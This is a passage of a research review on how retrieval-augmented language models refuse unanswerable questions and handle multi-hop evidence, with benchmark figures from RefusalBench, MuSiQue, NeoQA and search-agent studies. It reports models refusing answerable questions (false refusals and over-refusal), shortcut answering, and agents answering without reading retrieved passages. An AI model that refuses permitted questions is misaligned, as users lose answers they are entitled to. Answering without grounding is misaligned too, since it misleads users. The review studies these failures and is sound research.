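Muhamed and colleagues built a single-document version of their test, with 1,600 items, from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study could answer correctly before any changes. They built a multi-document version from another 100 questions. It has 1,506 items, each with ten passages, up to five of them relevant. They told the models to use only the supplied text, but allowed common-sense inference and arithmetic. To refuse, a model had to reply with a code such as REFUSE_CONTRADICTORY_CONTEXT. If several codes applied, it had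 to choose the one that came first in a fixed order, which put missing information last.

Muhamed and colleagues ran the tests in June and July 2025 and presented the work at the EACL conference in March 2026. With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4%.

No model had low rates of both missed and false refusals. With a single document, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused 62.8% of the answerable questions. The model o4-mini missed 21.5% and wrongly refused 17.8%. The Claude models fell between them, with about 11% missed refusals and 32% to 42% false ones. Across models, lower missed-refusal rates tended to go with higher false-refusal rates (a correlation of −0.78).

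Adding the two rates gives a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, with lower totals being better. A system that refused everything, nothing or a random selection would total 100%. GPT-4o's total was 67.1% and o4-mini's was 39.3%. GPT-4o therefore distinguished the two kinds of question less well than its low missed-refusal rate suggests.

GPT-4o's 62.8% does not mean it would refuse most ordinary questions, because the answerable items were the low-intensity ones, which Muhamed and colleagues had altered to look slightly doubtful. The prompt may also have contributed to the refusals, since it described seven reasons to refuse in detail. When Thakur and colleagues used RefusalBench's prompt on their *Minecraft* questions, models declined many that the documents did answer.

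#### Detecting a defect and naming it

Refusal accuracy in RefusalBench combines two skills:

refusal accuracy = share of unanswerable questions refused × share of those refusals with the right reason

GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the unanswerable questions but gave the right reason for only 54.1% of those refusals, so its refusal accuracy was about 52%. A user who only wants to avoid unsupported answers would care mostly about the refusal rate. The reason matters when the system has to act on the refusal, by searching again if information is missing or asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question.

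The models defaulted to "missing information", giving that answer in about a quarter of their responses on the single-document version, including many where the real problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. They correctly identified missing information in 76% to 98% of cases, but no model scored above 31.1% when the problem was the wrong level of detail. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on missing information and below 52% on every other defect.

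RefusalBench's headline scores therefore understate how well models do when a single document lacks the answer. But a model that gives "missing information" as its reason for almost every refusal would also score highly in that category, so GPT-4o's 98.2% does not show that it had worked out what was missing.

#### Scale and reasoning

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improves refusal, but their evidence on size is mixed. Refusal accuracy stayed below 17% in the Qwen 1.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It rose with size in the other two families, from 5.1% to 19.3% in OLMo-2 and about threefold between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. These results suggest that size can improve refusal but does not do so reliably. Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly, but they found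 no significant link between correct refusals and either size or release date.

The conclusion about reasoning rests on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, tested with budgets of up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning before replying. Its refusal accuracy rose by at most 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.7% to 56.1%.

Other studies found larger effects of reasoning, in both directions. In *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used questions based on real company queries, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B correctly refused 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version when the documents had a gap. The two versions were trained differently, so the extra reasoning may not be the only cause. In Thakur and colleagues' test, turning reasoning on without retrieval significantly lowered correct refusals in 8 of 13 models, by 14 points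 on average. The models mostly replaced admissions of uncertainty with claims that the item did not exist. With retrieval, the effect varied by model.

### When models refuse too much

Zhou, Huang and colleagues studied refusals of questions that a model could have answered (*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, AAAI 2026). They first worked out what each model knew by sampling 16 answers per question without documents. Then they supplied documents, choosing irrelevant ones that closely resembled the question. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B on Chinese questions from RGB.

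| Documents in the prompt | All questions refused | Questions it knew that it refused | Attempted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0% | 41.1% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 35.5% | 16.8% |
| One with the answer, nine irrelevant | 0% | 0% | 86.3% |

When given ten irrelevant documents, Qwen refused to answer more than a third of the questions it could answer without documents. These made up about half of its refusals, so a refusal was a poor indication that it couldn't answer the question unaided. When it did answer, it was much less accurate than without documents. Llama-3.1-8B also refused more of the questions it could answer unaided when it received only irrelevant documents.

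Zhou and colleagues call these errors "over-refusal". They are not false refusals as defined earlier, because the documents did not contain the answers. Whether they are errors depends on whether the user restricted the model to the documents. For a user who just wants an answer, the system did worse with irrelevant documents than with no retrieval. When one document did contain the answer, Qwen never refused, even with nine irrelevant documents beside it, whereas GPT-4o's false refusal rate on RefusalBench was 62.8%. This suggests that plain factual questions with intact evidence seldom cause false refusals, at least in Qwen.

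More demanding questions do cause them. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions that require skills such as combining documents, calculating or reading tables. The companies and products are all fictional, so models cannot answer from memory. To test refusal, they removed the relevant documents from each of the 54 questions and added three questions with contradictory evidence and three with text cut off at a chunk boundary. They told the models to answer from the context and to say so when it lacked the evidence. Each cell gives the result for the Japanese original, then for the English translation.

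| Model | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% / 96.7% | 14.8% / 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% / 93.3% | 3.7% / 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 88.3% | 0.0% / 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% / 86.7% | 3.7% / 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% / 83.3% | 20.4% / 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 handled unanswerable questions best of the 15 models in the study, but it also had the highest average rate of false refusals. GPT-5 did nearly as well on unanswerable questions with far fewer false refusals, which means much of Claude's caution was unnecessary. Llama-3.1-8B was weak on both measures, and Itai and colleagues suggest that a model may refuse when it can't do the reasoning, even though the evidence is there. Nearly all the models struggled when they received a large table as several shuffled chunks, often refusing even though the data was complete.

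With so few questions, small differences mean little. One unanswerable question changes a score by 1.7 percentage points, and one answerable question changes it by 1.9. Claude's 37.0% in English is 20 questions, compared with eight in Japanese. The questions were the same, so apart from chance, most of the difference must come from the language or the quality of the translation.

These scores for correct refusal are much higher than those on RefusalBench. In 54 of the 60 unanswerable cases, the evidence was missing entirely, and the models did not have to choose from a list of reasons. Scores were lower on company data. Miao and colleagues tested 13 models on 227 questions whose documents were on the right topic but did not contain enough evidence. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly refused only 42.7% of them, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused 6.6%. The questions came from logs of real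 use, and the prompts combined several requirements, such as a format, a role to play and rules for citing sources. The models may therefore have had more trouble noticing that evidence was missing, or they may have prioritized giving a reply that looked complete.

### What instructions to refuse achieve

Developers usually try to prevent missed refusals with an instruction in the prompt. As with the confidence cut-offs described earlier, stricter wording may reduce missed refusals but increase false ones. To reduce both, the model has to judge the evidence better, and an instruction may not help it do so.

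Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared several prompts on three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). One prompt told the model to answer only from the context. A second added a rule to abstain if the context was insufficient, and a third also asked the model to reason step by step about whether it was sufficient. When Setiawan replaced the gold passages with distractors, the models given the abstention rule answered at most 3% of the questions, but Llama answered fewer than 4% even without the rule. Every reply had to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which may have been enough to prompt Llama to abstain.

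The same rule was much less effective when a passage contained a false answer. Setiawan changed the key name or number in a gold passage and placed it among four distractors. With the explicit rule, the models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason first made little difference. Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure, which is a demanding standard because the altered context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition: it gives a definite answer. A model told to refuse when the context is insufficient has no reason to refuse here unless it knows that the passage is wrong.

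In the company data, Miao and colleagues compared prompts that included rules for handling problems in the evidence with prompts that did not. With the rules, all 13 models recognized contradictions significantly better, but only two gave significantly more correct refusals when the evidence had gaps. Both sides of a contradiction are visible in the text, but to notice a gap the model has to work out what an answer would require and check that nothing provides it. The prompts with and without rules belonged to different questions, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Only 69 of the questions with gaps came without rules, so the study could also have missed moderate improvements in refusal.

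Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested more recent models in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They gave the models a search tool for Wikipedia and removed every passage that could answer the question. In one condition, the prompt also told the model to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence. The table gives results for 257 questions from Natural Questions.

| Model and prompt | Refused | Wrong | Right from memory |
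|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no instruction | 0.8% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with instruction | 11.3% | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no instruction | 0.4% | 52.9% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with instruction | 21.4% | 50.6% | 22.2% |

(The remaining runs ended without an answer.)

Both models almost never refused without the instruction, and they answered most of the questions even with it. On a second set of 300 multi-hop questions, the instruction raised refusals from 2.3% to 16.7% for Sonnet and from 2.0% to 20.0% for Opus.

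Opus's additional refusals mostly replaced correct answers. On Natural Questions, its refusals rose by 21 percentage points, while its wrong answers fell by only 2.3 points and its correct answers from memory by 19.4. On the multi-hop questions, its wrong answers fell by 5.7 points and its correct ones by 12.3. The instruction therefore did more to restrict Opus to the documents than to prevent errors. Sonnet's correct answers fell by less than its wrong ones. Chandradevan and colleagues graded the answers by string matching, so the true error rates are probably lower than those in the table.

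The instruction did not visibly reduce accuracy on answerable questions. With the passages restored, accuracy on Natural Questions went from 46.7% to 47.9% for Sonnet and from 54.1% to 54.9% for Opus, and it also rose on the multi-hop questions. The short instruction therefore caused few false refusals, but most of the missed refusals remained. In contrast, RefusalBench's long list of refusal codes led models to decline many *Minecraft* questions that they could have answered. The two studies used different models and questions, so the wording of the instructions is only one possible reason for the difference.

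## Multi-hop benchmarks that supply the gold evidence

With a multi-hop question, an experimenter can change one part of the evidence and keep the rest. The Norwick question has two links, one from the library to its designer, Harriet Boyle, and one from Boyle to her birthplace, Dunmere. Boyle is the bridge entity, the name that connects the two facts. An experimenter can remove either link, move the two passages to different parts of the prompt, or add passages that imitate a link, as the one about Peter Lund does. The experimenter knows in advance how the system should respond to each change.

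This works only if the model needs both links. If it can get to "Dunmere" from one passage or from memory, a correct answer doesn't show that it combined the links. Many early multi-hop questions had this flaw.

### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

HotpotQA (2018) is a set of two-hop questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. In the usual version, each question comes with ten paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could take only one reasoning step, and it scored 67 F1 on HotpotQA, about as high as the best multi-hop models of the time. People who were given the questions without all the necessary paragraphs could still answer more than 80% of them.

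Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, describe a flawed HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is famous for. The reader is meant to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, first. But only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find the novel without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The Norwick question would have the same flaw if only one passage mentioned anyone's birthplace. The Lund passage prevents this by adding a second town.

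Models that take shortcuts should sometimes answer a multi-hop question correctly but fail on its parts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer … Sub-Questions?*, found that several leading HotpotQA models got many sub-questions wrong even when they answered the full question correctly. A program generated the sub-questions, so clumsy wording may explain some of the failures.

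### How a shortcut can beat honest reasoning

Trivedi and colleagues explain the problem with a small calculation. Suppose a question has k links, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the whole chain is

P(right by following the chain) = pᵏ

Suppose the model ignores the earlier links and guesses the end of the chain from the wording of the last step. This works with probability r, which doesn't depend on k, so the shortcut becomes more attractive as the chain gets longer. The table uses r = 0.7.

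| Links | Following the chain, p = 0.9 | Following the chain, p = 0.8 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

A model that gets each link right with probability p = 0.9 scores higher by following the chain when a question has two or three links, but higher by using a shortcut when it has four. On the longest questions, a model that follows the chain could therefore rank below one that doesn't. To prevent this, a benchmark needs questions for which r, the shortcut's success rate, is smaller than pᵏ, the probability of getting all k links right.

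Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue with this aim, by joining single questions from existing Wikipedia-based datasets. Two questions can form a chain if the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. The researchers blanked out that name and gave a trained model the second question with its gold paragraph and nine distractors. For the Norwick chain, the model would see "Where was ___ born?" If it could still pick out the right answer, they discarded the link. They also discarded opening questions that a model could answer without any text. They kept 26.5% of the final links and 74.5% of the opening ones.

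MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions with two to four links. The researchers found distractors by searching with the sub-questions after removing the bridge names. For the Norwick question, this search would return passages about other architects and other people's birthplaces. A model that could read only one paragraph scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier benchmarks.

Some questions can still be answered through shortcuts. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the blanking test on the finished validation questions, 79.0% of the final links passed, so about a fifth were still guessable to some degree. The filters also didn't account for how much later models would memorize. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) asked a language model who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and it correctly named Mike Medavoy without any documents. They also asked which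 county contains the birthplace of a man called Mark Dismore, and the model answered "Hancock County" from a paragraph about a town in that county. When they asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

### Removing one link

MuSiQue also has an unanswerable version of each question. To make it, Trivedi and colleagues chose one of the question's reasoning steps at random, removed every paragraph containing the answer to that step, and replaced them with other distractors. They scored the two versions together, and a model that misjudged whether either one was answerable scored zero on the pair. A model that always answers or always refuses therefore scores zero overall. One of the researchers checked 50 of the labels by hand and agreed with 45, so perhaps a tenth of the labels are wrong.

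This procedure often removes more than one link. Both gold passages about the Norwick Library's architect contain Boyle's name, so the procedure would delete both to make the first link unanswerable. The model would then never be tested on the case more likely to draw an ungrounded answer, in which a passage gives Boyle's birthplace but nothing connects Boyle to the library.

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NeoQA*, created questions for which one of two needed facts was missing. They also wanted to prevent models from answering from memory, because they had found that GPT-4 Turbo, without documents, answered old news-quiz questions much better than recent ones. They had GPT-4o invent 15 timelines of ten news events each, with fictional people and organisations, and write 1,800 articles about them. They knew which articles contained each fact, so they could withhold one fact and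 leave the other in place. The model could receive up to 120 articles at once and chose among seven options, including "unanswerable".

The best of the seven open models tested in full, Qwen2.5-32B, answered 79.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it had complete evidence. When a fact was missing, it chose "unanswerable" only 41.7% of the time. It did worse on questions with a subtly altered premise (38.6%) and on questions that asked for a detail the articles never gave (26.7%). GPT-4 Turbo, tested on a smaller sample, had a wider gap, scoring 88% with complete evidence and 25.3% with a fact missing.

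The models found a missing bridge hardest to detect. In the Norwick example, the bridge is missing when the passage that names Boyle as the architect is deleted and the one about her birth is kept. When the models tested on NeoQA failed to decline such a question, they mostly gave the answer that would have been correct with the full evidence (69.7% to 90.7% of errors, depending on the model). When the final fact was missing, they mostly chose a wrong option (52.9% to 77.9% of errors). Without the bridge, the answer "Dunmere" is true but ungrounded, because nothing in the prompt connects Boyle to the library.

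Qwen2.5-14B mostly declined to answer questions with a missing bridge when it received only the relevant articles. After the researchers added 80 irrelevant articles, it often answered as though the bridge were present.

Models can't recall NeoQA's fictional events, but they can still make informed guesses about them. When Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo four options, no articles and no way to decline, it answered 53.6% of the multi-hop questions correctly, about twice the rate expected by chance. On questions about the time between two events, it scored 24.4%, about the same as chance. The researchers found no obvious clues in the multi-hop questions and suspect that GPT-4 Turbo can partly predict what GPT-4o, a related model, invented. Correct answers on NeoQA may therefore overstate how well models read, although a guess still counts as an error when the evidence is incomplete.

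### Removing the whole chain

A test that removes all the relevant evidence is much easier. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) simulated a failed search by giving models five irrelevant documents that resembled the gold ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Gemma-4-31B-It identified the question as unanswerable in more than 99% of cases, and GPT-5-nano did so in about 94%. These models are newer than most of those tested on NeoQA, so the results are not directly comparable. A high TRIAD score is also weak evidence that a model would detect one missing link, because the test leaves no gold evidence that could suggest an answer.

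TRIAD is mainly meant to let organisations generate multi-hop questions from their own documents. A language model writes each question, and a second model rejects it if a single document is enough to answer it. This check catches many shortcuts, but not all. Human reviewers judged that 91% of the sampled questions based on HotpotQA's documents and 85% of those based on MuSiQue's needed all the supporting passages.

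Shortcuts had also affected MultiHop-RAG, which Tang and Yang released in 2024 as one of the first multi-hop benchmarks designed for RAG. It has 2,556 questions about news articles, most of them drawing on two to four pieces of text. GPT-4 could solve nearly 90% of them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, measured how much of that success needed multi-hop reasoning. They compared models' scores on the normal questions with their scores on a probe that reveals how far they can succeed without connecting the facts:

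cheatability = F1 on the probe / F1 on the normal questions

For MultiHop-RAG, the ratio reached 96.7%, so at least one model performed almost as well when it could not connect the facts. For the researchers' own questions, called CRUMQs, the highest ratio was 23.6%. The largest reduction they report is 81.0%.

To create CRUMQs, Liu and colleagues took a document collection and gathered recent articles on the same topics from outside it. A language model then wrote questions that each combined two to six pieces of text, at least one of them from the outside articles, so the collection contained at most part of the evidence for any question. RAG systems using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave acceptable responses to only 23% to 28% of these questions.

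The systems also gave the expected answer to 12% to 19% of the questions, even though the collection was not supposed to contain it, so some questions could still be answered from memory. The low scores may also partly reflect badly written questions. Even with all the evidence, the models' answer F1 reached at most 31.9, compared with up to 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. A language model both wrote and checked the questions, and the researchers reviewed only some of them by hand. Low cheatability means only that a question resists shortcuts, so it does not show that a careful reader could answer it.

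### Imitating a link

Yun and colleagues rewrite the evidence for MuSiQue questions, replacing every answer along the chain with a fictional one so that a model relying on memory will be wrong. They then add a false trail branching off at each link. In a rewritten Norwick collection, the architect might be Ines Calloway, born in Tarrow. One false trail would begin with Marcus Venn, who restored the library, and lead to his birthplace. Another would start correctly with Calloway but lead to the town where she studied. Both trails end at a town, so a model can't choose the answer by its type.

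The researchers made these changes in stages. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Evidence in the prompt | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages | 59.08% | 34.96% |
| Fictional versions of the gold passages | 50.86% | 24.77% |
| Fictional versions and false trails | 47.74% | 19.30% |
| No documents | 0% | 0% |

Changing the facts lowered both models' scores more than adding the false trails did. Yun and colleagues attribute this loss to the difficulty of overriding remembered facts. But changing the facts also removed any help from memory, so a model that had relied on memory for some of its right answers would lose them even if it could use the new facts without difficulty.

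The false trails' effect on Gemini is uncertain because the paper's main results give Gemini's final score as 44.27%, not 47.74%. The lower figure is more likely to be right, since it matches the average of Gemini's scores on two-, three- and four-link questions, weighted by the number of each type in MuSiQue's development set. If so, the false trails lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points rather than 3.1, slightly more than the 5.5 points that Qwen lost.

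Most models scored lower on longer chains. GPT-4o scored 43.84% with two links, 36.71% with three and 31.85% with four. Gemini scored about 45% with two or three links and 40.74% with four. Each additional link also adds another false trail, so both chain length and false trails contribute to these declines.

### Moving the links apart

Earlier experiments moved a single passage containing the answer around the prompt. With two gold passages, researchers can test whether one in a good position makes up for one in a bad position. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, two of them gold, in three blocks of six at the beginning, middle and end. The models answered 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue in their own words and 402 multiple-choice questions from NeoQA.

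In one test, the researchers put both gold passages in the same block and varied the distance between them. In the other, they put the passages in different blocks. On MuSiQue, varying the distance within a block changed accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on average, while moving both passages to another block changed it by 8.3 points on average.

Ministral-8B, a small open model from 2024, had some of the largest differences in accuracy by passage position. It got 29.71% of the MuSiQue questions right when both gold passages were in the first block and 18.67% when both were in the middle. With one passage in each position, it scored 21.54%, below the 24.19% average of the other two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect", meaning that the less visible passage limits the model's accuracy.

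Two simple models of a chain make different predictions about such a split. Suppose that a model notices a passage in the first block with probability a and one in the middle with probability m, and that it combines two noticed facts correctly with probability c. If it notices each passage independently, the probabilities multiply:

both early: c · a²  both in the middle: c · m²  split: c · a · m

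The split score should then be the geometric mean of the other two, which for Ministral is √(29.71 × 18.67) = 23.6%. If the less visible passage alone sets the limit, the three scores are

both early: c · a  both in the middle: c · m  split: c · min(a, m)

and the split score should equal the lower of the other two, 18.67%. The difference matters for anyone trying to improve a system. With a = 0.9, m = 0.6 and c = 1, the product model predicts 54% for the split and the weakest-link model 60%. Raising a to 1 would lift the first prediction to 60% and leave the second unchanged.

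The table applies both models to scores that Zhang and colleagues report for MuSiQue.

| Model and blocks | Product predicts | Weakest link predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, beginning and middle | 23.6% | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, beginning and middle | 31.7% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, beginning and end | 31.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, beginning and middle | 35.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
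| Qwen2.5-32B, beginning and end | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.7% |

The product prediction is closer in the first two rows and the weakest-link prediction in the other three. Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly below even the weakest-link prediction, though the researchers tested it on only 600 questions. In every row, the split score is below the product prediction, so a well-placed passage did less to offset a badly placed one than it would if the chances of noticing each passage were independent.

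The effect may also depend on where the early passage sits within its block. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ministral scored 37.1% on split evidence when each gold passage came first in its block, but 28.1% when each came last. The higher score exceeds the 34.3% average for evidence kept together in the two blocks, so part of the apparent weakest link on this dataset may be an advantage for the first document in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues report much less variation by position within blocks on MuSiQue.

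Multiplication also predicts accuracy on longer chains poorly. Given only the gold passages, Qwen2.5-14B answered 41.6% of two-link MuSiQue questions correctly. If the links were independent and equally hard, it should have answered about 17% of the four-link questions correctly (0.416² = 0.173), but it answered 48.2%. The four-link questions are a different set, and some may have easier links or better clues, so pᵏ is more useful for showing how errors can accumulate than for forecasting a score.

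### Failing to notice and failing to combine

A model can answer wrongly because it missed one or both of the two gold documents, or because it found both and failed to connect them. To separate these failures, Zhang and colleagues added a hint to the prompt that named the two gold documents by number and told the model to rely on them. The hint should help if the model had missed a document, but make little difference if it had found both and could not combine them.

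The table gives Ministral's results on MuSiQue.

| Condition | Both passages in the first block | Both in the middle block |
|---|---|---|
| 18 documents, no hint | 29.7% | 18.7% |
| 18 documents, with hint | 31.4% | 26.5% |
| Gold passages only | 37.4% | 37.4% |

The hint helped most where the evidence was hardest to see, and cut the difference between the two blocks from 11.0 points to 4.9. All the other models also improved significantly on MuSiQue. Much of the effect of position therefore seems to come from models overlooking evidence.

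The 7.8-point gain in the middle block is only an upper bound on the points lost to overlooked evidence, and only if the model follows the hint. The hint identifies the right passages, but it also lets the model ignore the other 16, so a model that had found both gold facts but confused them with a distractor would improve too. If the model partly ignored the hint, overlooked passages could account for a larger loss than the gain suggests.

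Models tend to follow such hints, even misleading ones. When the hint named two wrong documents, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy with evidence in the first block fell from 38.2% to 19.0%. Misleading hints did little harm on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its questions often need two facts that a model can look up separately, such as two dates, whereas in MuSiQue the model needs the first answer to find the second. But NeoQA also supplied answer options, which may have helped the models find the right facts despite the hints.

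Even when given only the gold evidence, Ministral was marked wrong on 62.6% of MuSiQue questions. Some of these results reflect strict scoring rather than a failure to combine facts. The researchers required an exact match with the answer key and estimate that a more lenient rule would raise MuSiQue scores by 8 to 15 points.

The extra documents hurt performance less when models reasoned before answering. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, a small model, matched or exceeded its gold-only score in its reasoning mode even with all 18 documents. But they note in their appendix that on MuSiQue every model, including this one, did worse with the added documents than with the gold passages alone. The result therefore seems to hold only for NeoQA, where Qwen3-8B's gold-only score was 71.6%. On MuSiQue the hint still improved the reasoning mode by 2.6 to 5.4 points, so the model was still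 overlooking some evidence. Reasoning also used about six times as many output tokens. The study included no model above 32 billion parameters, so it can't show whether larger models have the same weakness.

### When the gold passage lacks the fact

All these tests assume that the gold passages contain what the question needs. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) checked this assumption in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini to break 2,417 MuSiQue questions into sub-questions and retrieved three passages for each sub-question. A judge model, which did not see the expected answer, then decided whether the passages collected so far could answer that sub-question.

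| Outcome | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage missing | 1,962 | 30.7% |
| Gold passage present, fact missing | 1,749 | 27.3% |
| Gold passage and fact both present | 2,690 | 42.0% |

A standard retrieval score would count the links in the second row as successes. Mo and colleagues call them "extraction failures", which sounds like a reading error, but by their account the passage didn't state the fact the generator needed to extract.

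They then tried to supply the missing links by searching again with a rephrased question or by choosing the best three of 20 candidate passages. These methods raised accuracy by 8.6% and 25.3% when the gold passage had been missing. When the passage was present but did not state the fact, accuracy fell by 0.5%. Another search could have helped if a different passage had stated the fact, but the researchers found no such passage in 97.7% of these cases.

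The 27.3% depends on a loose definition of "present". When Mo and colleagues counted only links whose own gold passage the system had retrieved, the fact was missing from 598 of 3,275 links (18.3%), or about 9% of all links. On this count, passages without their fact account for less than a fifth of the links that the judge found unanswerable, rather than the paper's headline figure of 47% of failures. The problem was also smaller on HotpotQA, at 3.1% of links.

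The judge's strictness may inflate even the lower figure. Human annotators agreed with the judge in 184 of 200 cases, and in 12 of the 16 disagreements they thought the passages did answer the sub-question. Many such cases depend on interpretation. One MuSiQue question asks for the county of Lloyd Dane's birthplace, and its gold passage describes him as a racing driver "from Eldon, Missouri". Most readers would take that as his birthplace, but a strict judge could reject the passage because people are often "from" a town where they were not born.

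Some of the gaps may come from how MuSiQue's links were created. More than a third of the sub-questions were written in shorthand taken from database facts, such as a film and its distributor. A passage can mention both names without stating how they are related. In such cases, "gold" may mean only that the dataset pairs the passage with the fact, which is a weaker condition than sufficient context as Joren and colleagues define it.

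Questions with more links are more likely to have a fact missing from their gold passages. If each passage had an independent 81.7% chance of stating its fact, both facts would be present for 67% of two-link questions, and all four for 45% of four-link questions. The real figures could be higher because the judge was strict, but these estimates suggest that 100% is not a realistic ceiling for the gold-only condition. A benchmark would also count a model's correct refusal to answer a question with missing evidence as a false refusal.

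Missing facts did not always lead to wrong answers. A smaller model, trained on the judge's labels, flagged links that seemed to lack their fact. Questions with no flagged links were answered correctly 68.7% of the time, those with one flagged link 52.9%, and those with four 8.5%. The smaller model made mistakes, but an accuracy above 50% with one fact apparently missing suggests that memory and shortcuts still contribute to MuSiQue scores.

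## Studies of search agents on multi-hop questions

A search agent chooses its own queries, so its evidence depends partly on its decisions. Researchers record each query, result and reply so they can find the first step at which the agent had enough evidence and see whether it then answered, refused or kept searching. Experiments with fixed documents can't separate these stages because the model receives everything at once.

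Agents can also fail in ways that a generator with fixed documents cannot. An agent may answer without opening the documents it found, stop looking for a fact it still needs, or use up its searches without answering.

### Answering before reading

In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents a search tool that listed five passages with short snippets, and a second tool that opened a passage in full. The agents answered 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks. At minimal reasoning effort, gpt-5-mini often answered without opening any passage. Roh and Han then ran the same questions with a program that rejected any answer given before the agent had opened a passage.

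| Benchmark | Answered without reading | Gain on those questions when forced to read | Accuracy on all questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 of 1,000 | 14.9 points | 79.6% → 82.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 of 1,000 | 19.9 points | 64.4% → 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | 617 of 1,000 | 14.9 points | 34.2% → 43.6% |

On MuSiQue, a gain of 14.9 points over 617 questions is about 92 more correct answers, nearly all of the overall gain. When the model had answered HotpotQA questions without reading, relying on snippets or memory, it had been right 58.1% of the time, so measuring accuracy alone would miss much of the problem.

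Extra text in the prompt does not fully explain the improvement. When Roh and Han pasted the top-ranked passage into the conversation instead of making the agent open one, accuracy rose by 3.9 points on MuSiQue, stayed about the same on HotpotQA and fell by 7.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They suspect that the agent makes better use of text it has asked for, but don't consider this proven.

Requiring the agent to read helped only when it had been skipping its reading. At medium reasoning effort, gpt-5-mini read much more reliably, and the requirement changed its accuracy by 0, −7 and −4 points on samples of 100 questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it failed eight questions that it had previously answered correctly, and all eight runs reached the ten-step limit.

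Giving a model more room to reason doesn't always make it read more before answering. When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, the share of questions it answered without reading rose by 5.7 percentage points on HotpotQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue, and its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small, cheap model, but training agents to search may not stop them from answering early. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that another study, SeekBench, found that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs.

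### Searches that lose track of the question

When an agent answers wrongly without having retrieved the gold passage, the retriever may have been unable to find the passage, or the agent may never have searched for it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *Beyond Retrieval Failure* by changing only how the agent keeps track of its task. If the same retriever then finds the passage in the same collection, the retriever was already capable of finding it. But a passage that stays missing might still be found with a query that wasn't tried.

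One question asks who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. Frederick Douglass published it, and the expected answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. The agent searched for the newspaper, its publisher and the marriage at once, and found William Cooper Nell, who had only written for the paper. It then searched for Nell's wife.

To prevent this, Wei and colleagues added a register, a list of sub-questions still to answer. For the Norwick question, the entries would be "Who designed the library?" and "Where was that person born?" Each search targets an open entry. The model then adds notes and supporting passages to the register and decides whether the entry is resolved. A program outside the model stops open entries from disappearing without a stated reason. The agent answers when no entry remains open or after 15 rounds.

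The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with and without the register, and assigned each wrong answer one cause.

| Cause | Without register | With register |
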